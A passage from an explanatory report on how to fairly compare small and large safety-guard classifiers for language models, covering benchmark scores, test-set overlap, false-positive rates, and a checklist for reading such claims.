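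The times reported for GLiGuard itself are credible. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a separate family of encoders, also called GLiGuard, and reports times measured on an A100. A 209M encoder closely related to Fastino's took 21 milliseconds per text. The 8B YuFeng-XGuard, which outputs its verdict in about one token, took 51 milliseconds, and WildGuard took 744. The encoder was therefore more than 30 times as fast as WildGuard but only about twice as fast as YuFeng-XGuard. An encoder's speed advantage depends mainly on how much text the large guard generates.

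### Outside tests

Fastino used five of the seven English prompt sets in Qwen's report, leaving out ToxicChat and the first Aegis test. Superlinked has since measured GLiGuard's F1 on ToxicChat at 57.6. Of the six models in Fastino's comparison, only Llama Guard 4 has a lower ToxicChat score in Qwen's report (51.3), while WildGuard has 70.8. Adding ToxicChat to the five prompt sets would lower GLiGuard's average to 82.7 and move it from fourth place to fifth, behind NemoGuard.

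That comparison is uncertain because Superlinked doesn't describe its method. Superlinked reports an F1 of only 24.7 for Granite Guardian 3.0 2B on the same dataset, barely above the 22.5 a classifier would get by flagging every prompt in the part researchers usually score. Superlinked may have used the full test half, where toxic prompts are rarer and every model's F1 would be lower.

*GLIGuard LLMGuardrails Prompt Safety LoRA Adapter*, by the developer clallier, reports that the original GLiGuard had a precision of 88.9% but a recall of only 47.1% on 2,360 prompts from prompt-injection datasets. This is weaker evidence against Fastino's claim, since an attempt to override a chatbot's instructions may not ask for anything harmful. Clallier had also trained an improved version on the same datasets and was using the original as the baseline to beat.

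### What survives

The best evidence for GLiGuard is its comparison with WildGuard, because the two models learned mainly from the same examples. WildGuard has at least 23 times as many parameters, yet both average 80.6 on the three mixed prompt sets. GLiGuard is 4.5 points ahead on Aegis 2.0, about three behind on OpenAI Moderation and slightly behind on WildGuardTest. Na's result with LeanGuard, another encoder that matched a larger decoder trained on the same data, makes the tie more believable. The tie still depends on Fastino having used the same formula and test items as Qwen. Superlinked's ToxicChat result, if comparable, would also put WildGuard ahead.

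"Competitive" is therefore a fair description of GLiGuard's results on English prompts, but "matches or exceeds" is too strong, because three of the six larger models have higher prompt averages in Fastino's own numbers. For responses, the published scores don't support either description until someone explains the SafeRLHF result. A company that needs a fast first check on English prompts has good reason to try GLiGuard, probably with the simplest of the four rules if it cares about false alarms.

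## What does a fair comparison require?

Which comparison is fair depends on the question. A researcher may want to know whether larger models recognise harm better, or which way of training a classifier works best. A company wants to know which product to deploy.

| Question | What should be the same | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Does size help? | Model family, training data, effort spent on tuning, test | Number of parameters |
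| Which training recipe is better? | Starting model, effort spent on tuning, test | The part of the recipe under study |
| Which product should a company deploy? | Test items, policy, conditions for measuring speed | Everything inside the products |

Most claims that a small classifier matches a larger one are headlined as results about size, but they come from comparisons of finished products. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues point out in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) that published comparisons of guard models change several factors at once.

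### A grid for the question about size

To measure the effect of size, researchers need to test a small and a large model from the same family, each before and after fine-tuning on the same examples. The numbers in this grid are invented. They give recall at a 1% false-positive rate on test data from a source neither model trained on.

| Invented recall scores | Before tuning | After tuning | Gain from tuning |
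|---|---|---|---|
| Small model (1B) | 52 | 80 | 28 |
| Large model (8B) | 70 | 86 | 16 |
| Gain from size | 18 | 6 | |

A typical announcement would compare the tuned small model (80) with the untuned large one (70) and report a 10-point lead, which exists only because the large model wasn't tuned. Tuning adds 16 points to the large model, which puts it 6 points ahead of the small one. Tuning also makes size matter less in this grid, since it shrinks the gap between the models from 18 points to 6.

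Readers can't work out the missing fourth score from the other three. If the tuned large model had scored 80, size would have made no difference after tuning. If it had scored 74, the small model would have been the better one to tune. The announcement would look the same whatever the missing score was.

OpenAI's results for gpt-oss are rare in including all four scores, for the small and large models before and after tuning. On its internal test, going from 20b to 120b adds 0.4 points before the safeguard training and 2.7 points after it, so in this case tuning didn't make size matter less. Alderete and colleagues, most of whom work for the AI monitoring company Fiddler AI, report three of the four scores. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of harmful and harmless items that a model gets right. Their 400M models scored about 50% before tuning, which is chance, and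 78.0% to 84.6% after it. An untuned 8B model from another family scored 76.8% to 78.9%, which they treat as a reference point, not as a test of size.

*ExpGuard* (2026), a paper on moderation in specialised domains, reports results for tuned models at several sizes. Its 1.5B model beats every larger guard from other developers on the paper's own test set. But when the researchers trained a 14B model on the same data, it had the highest average F1 of all, 88.9.

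### Equal effort in training

A fair comparison gives both models the same data and equally well-chosen training settings. Alderete and colleagues compared full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's weights, with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. They trained a 400M encoder 15 times with each method.

Full fine-tuning led LoRA by 2.1 points when both used customary learning rates (the learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights). The researchers then searched six learning rates for each method and repeated the comparison with the best ones. LoRA led by 0.4 points, and the 90% interval for the difference lay well within the two-point margin they had fixed in advance. Full fine-tuning's original lead had come mostly from a poor learning rate for LoRA.

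The same thing could happen in a comparison of model sizes. A developer who spends months tuning a small model and then trains the large one once, with the same settings, may underestimate the large model.

Two classifiers built from the same starting model can still differ in several parts of their training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of any one part. Wu and colleagues note that Qwen3Guard 8B and YuFeng-XGuard 8B both started from Qwen3-8B, but YuFeng-XGuard had 2.80 million training examples and Qwen3Guard had 1.19 million. YuFeng-XGuard scored higher on reasoning and answers. Wu and colleagues call this evidence for more data "suggestive rather than causal" because the two developers also labelled their data and tuned their models differently. Training one model on different fractions of the same dataset, as Na did with LeanGuard, would be a better test of the effect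 of the amount of data.

### What the test needs

**A fair comparison needs test data from a source that no model trained on.** In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained jailbreak detectors on public data. One was LightGBM, a set of decision trees that works mainly from word frequencies and runs on an ordinary processor. When the training and test items came from the same nine sources, LightGBM scored within one point of a fine-tuned 2B model. They then trained on four sources and tested on the other five, and LightGBM and all the other word-frequency classifiers had an F1 below 0.43. Flagging every item would have scored about 0.98, because 97% of the test items were attacks.

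A dataset's official training and test sets may overlap. Alderete and colleagues found that 219 of the 1,964 test prompts in Aegis 2.0 also appear in its training data, 34 of them with a different label. They removed the duplicates before scoring.

Most of the work in testing on an unseen source is writing and labelling new items. The items also have to stay private, because developers can train on a test once it is public.

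**Every model should be tested under the same policy.** Otherwise the test penalises some models for following different rules. Testers should give each model the test's policy in the fullest form it can use. If a guard has a fixed policy, they also need a separate score on items that all the models' policies would treat alike. Someone has to identify those items, and using only them makes the test smaller.

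**A fair comparison sets thresholds on separate data.** Any setting chosen on the test set can inflate the score. Alderete and colleagues first tuned LoRA's learning rate on their test set and gained 1.0 to 1.3 points. They calculated that picking the best result on that set could produce a 1.0-point gain by chance alone, so they moved the search to other data.

The testers should then compare recall at the same false-positive rate. Measuring that rate precisely takes many harmless items. If a classifier flags 10 of 1,000 harmless items, its measured rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 0.5% and 1.8%. With 10,000 items and the same measured rate, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%. Harmless messages are easy to find in real traffic, but people still have to check that they are harmless.

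**The test needs enough harmless and borderline items.** Alderete and colleagues' tuned 400M models matched or beat the untuned 8B model on Aegis 2.0, but they wrongly flagged 27% to 66% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, which are meant to sound harmful. The 8B model flagged 2% to 3%. A test without such prompts would not have revealed the small models' worst fault. Borderline items are expensive to label because annotators disagree about them more often.

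Oblakov and colleagues found a similar problem by keeping one test set untouched until they had finished their 0.6B guard. On the main set they had used during development, the guard wrongly flagged 4% of safe responses. On the reserved set, it wrongly flagged 40 of 71 (56%), a weakness that testing on the development set had not revealed. The reserved sample is small, but even the lower end of the 95% interval is 45%. The rate for ordinary responses is probably much lower, because the reserved set consists of role-play replies to jailbreak attempts.

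A fair comparison requires paired confidence intervals and a margin, fixed in advance, for how large a difference still counts as a match. Without them, a tie may only mean that the test was too small to find a difference. A margin of a point or two requires thousands of labelled items. Claims about a training method also need repeated training runs. Over three runs, *ExpGuard*'s F1 for responses on its own test ranged from 91.4 to 93.3, a wider spread than many published gaps between small and large guards.

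**A fair comparison requires scores measured by one tester on the same items.** WildGuard's F1 on ToxicChat is 70.8 in Qwen's report and 43.5 in the comparison by Oblakov and colleagues. Its scores on OpenAI Moderation are nearly the same in both reports (72.1 and 72.7), so the two teams probably used different parts or versions of ToxicChat. A developer who tested a new guard the way one team did and copied WildGuard's score from the other team's report could misstate the difference between the two guards by about 27 points. Oblakov and colleagues avoided this by running all 35 guards themselves, each with its published prompt format. That takes computing time and separate code for each guard.

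A fair comparison requires **disclosure of the training data, teacher models and prompts**, because readers can't judge most of the other requirements without this information. Publishing these details can help competitors, and some training data is too dangerous or too restricted by licences to release. In those cases, it would still help to publish a list of sources and the results of a search for overlap between the training and test data, like the one by Oblakov and colleagues. They also report that their guard falls from third place to fifth without the three groups of tests they made themselves.

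### The Artificial Analysis comparison

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, worked with NVIDIA to compare guard models, OpenAI's moderation service and two general models. It gave each one the same 7,232 prompts.

| Test set | Prompts | Share harmful | F1 for flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 1,699 | 44% | 61 |
| ToxicChat | 5,083 | About 7% | About 13 |
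| XSTest | 450 | 44% | 62 |

The headline score is the unweighted average of the three F1 scores. A classifier that flagged everything would average about 45 here and about 68 on the seven sets that Qwen used. About 5,900 of the prompts are harmless, which is enough to measure false alarms well, though only the 250 from XSTest were written to sound harmful. Artificial Analysis tested only prompts, so the results don't apply to responses.

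Artificial Analysis charts recall separately from specificity, the share of harmless prompts that a model lets through, so readers can see which error each model tends to make. Some models caught more harm but blocked more harmless prompts, and others did the reverse. Artificial Analysis concludes that there is no single best guardrail and that companies should lean towards whichever error does them less harm.

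Some guards, such as Qwen3Guard, used only their built-in format, and others, such as WildGuard, used the prompt their developers recommend. Guards that accept a policy, such as ShieldGemma, got a broad one written by Artificial Analysis.

No model got hints about a particular dataset. This prevented one kind of unfair advantage, but it also kept guard models that can adapt to a test's policy from doing so.

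The comparison covers both sizes of gpt-oss and both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard, all run by Artificial Analysis. The two sizes of each model had identical instructions, so readers can judge the effect of size. But the ordinary models had much shorter instructions than the safeguard models, so the effect of OpenAI's safeguard training can't be isolated. Rerunning the ordinary models with the safeguard models' policy would fix this at little cost.

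For a buyer, this is a much better comparison than a table of scores copied from different papers. However, Artificial Analysis compared the models' yes-or-no outputs without matching their false-positive rates, and it doesn't give confidence intervals. WildGuard also has its in-distribution advantage on WildGuardTest.

Artificial Analysis said the work was less than a full benchmark. The index it launched in December 2026, described in *Toward a safer future* (2026), doesn't replace a benchmark of classifiers because it measures how well chatbots refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

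### The Prism model card

VertexAGI made Prism Safety 1 Micro, a 1.7B guard model, by fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B on about 15,900 examples. The model card compares it with its untuned base and with a larger NVIDIA guard on 1,600 items, half of them harmful, from four public datasets.

| Model | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, untuned | 69.4% | 79.5% | 40.7% |
| Prism Safety 1 Micro | 78.4% | 86.5% | 29.8% |
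| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 84.4% | 90.8% | 22.0% |

The card is more informative than most announcements because it includes the untuned base model, which shows that tuning added 9 points of accuracy. Recall rose and false alarms fell, so the tuned model is better at telling harmful items from harmless ones and doesn't just flag more or less often.

VertexAGI also removed test items from the training data, named the larger models that wrote the explanations in that data, and used separate data to choose a recommended threshold. It says that Prism doesn't beat the larger guard.

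The card's results can't show whether Prism trails the NVIDIA guard by 6 points because of size, training data or both. The two models have different bases and different training data, and VertexAGI tested neither Prism's untuned base nor a larger model trained on Prism's data. The size difference is also smaller than the card's "roughly 5x". NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* page lists a 4B base model, which is about 2.4 times Prism's size.

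At default settings, Prism's recall is 4 points lower than the NVIDIA guard's, but Prism also raises more false alarms. Judging by the card's results for Prism at six thresholds, Prism would catch roughly 80% of harmful items at the NVIDIA guard's false-positive rate of 22%, about 11 points below the NVIDIA guard's recall.

The same problem affects the one result that VertexAGI presents as a win. On BeaverTails, Prism caught 79.5% of harmful responses and the NVIDIA guard caught 76.0%. The sample is balanced, so the published accuracy implies false-positive rates of about 30% for Prism and 14% for the NVIDIA guard. The difference in recall is also only seven responses out of 200, which could easily be chance. The card has no confidence intervals, but the overall gap of 6 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

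### Is full matching worth the cost?

A company that advertises its guard as equal to an 8B model can afford to train an 8B model for the comparison. Liu and colleagues trained their 8B guard in about 31 hours on one H100 processor, which would cost less than $100 at an assumed price of $3 an hour. A search like that of Alderete and colleagues, with six learning rates and five runs of each, would take about 930 hours and cost about $2,800, which may be too much for a student. Training on a dataset as large as Qwen's would cost more, but the developer could train both sizes on a sample of it.

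A stronger objection is that developers can't retrain a closed model with their own data and methods. They can tune a large open model instead, which would show whether size helps in that family but not how well a tuned GPT-6.1 Sol would do. In the best available comparison with a closed model, developers give it a full policy, some examples and reasonable settings. They should then claim only that the small classifier matched that version of the model with those instructions.

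A company choosing between two finished guards needs to run both on its own traffic, under its own policy, and count the errors, delays and costs. It doesn't need the grid, because its choice doesn't depend on whether the better guard won because of its size or its training data.

But a company that plans to fine-tune a guard needs to know how the tuned models compare so it can decide which size to start from. Someone writing a paper about model size also needs the grid.

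### Checks to make from a paper alone

Some papers use a score that favours small models by design. Minko and colleagues divide average F1 by the base-2 logarithm of the number of parameters, and all their small encoders lead on this measure. By the same formula, a 200M-parameter guard with an F1 of 80 would rank above an 8B guard with an F1 of 95. A fair comparison treats accuracy and cost separately.

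| Check | What to do |
|---|---|
| Did the larger model train on the same data? | If not, don't treat the result as evidence about size. |
| Which tests share a source with the training data? | Recalculate the average without them. |
| Which tests have no harmless items? | Recalculate the average without them too. |
| Does the paper give false-positive rates? | If not, and half the items are harmful, calculate the rate as 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy. |
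| Did every model keep one setting across all tests? | If one model used its best setting on each test, look for its score at a fixed setting. |
| Did the developer run the other models? | If not, check that the copied scores use the same items and formula. |
| Is the gap larger than chance? | With n items, be wary of accuracy gaps below about 100/√n points (2.4 points for 1,700 items). |
| Does the size ratio refer to the strongest opponent? | Recalculate it for the best of the larger models. |
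| Does the score include model size? | Use the original accuracy or F1 instead. |
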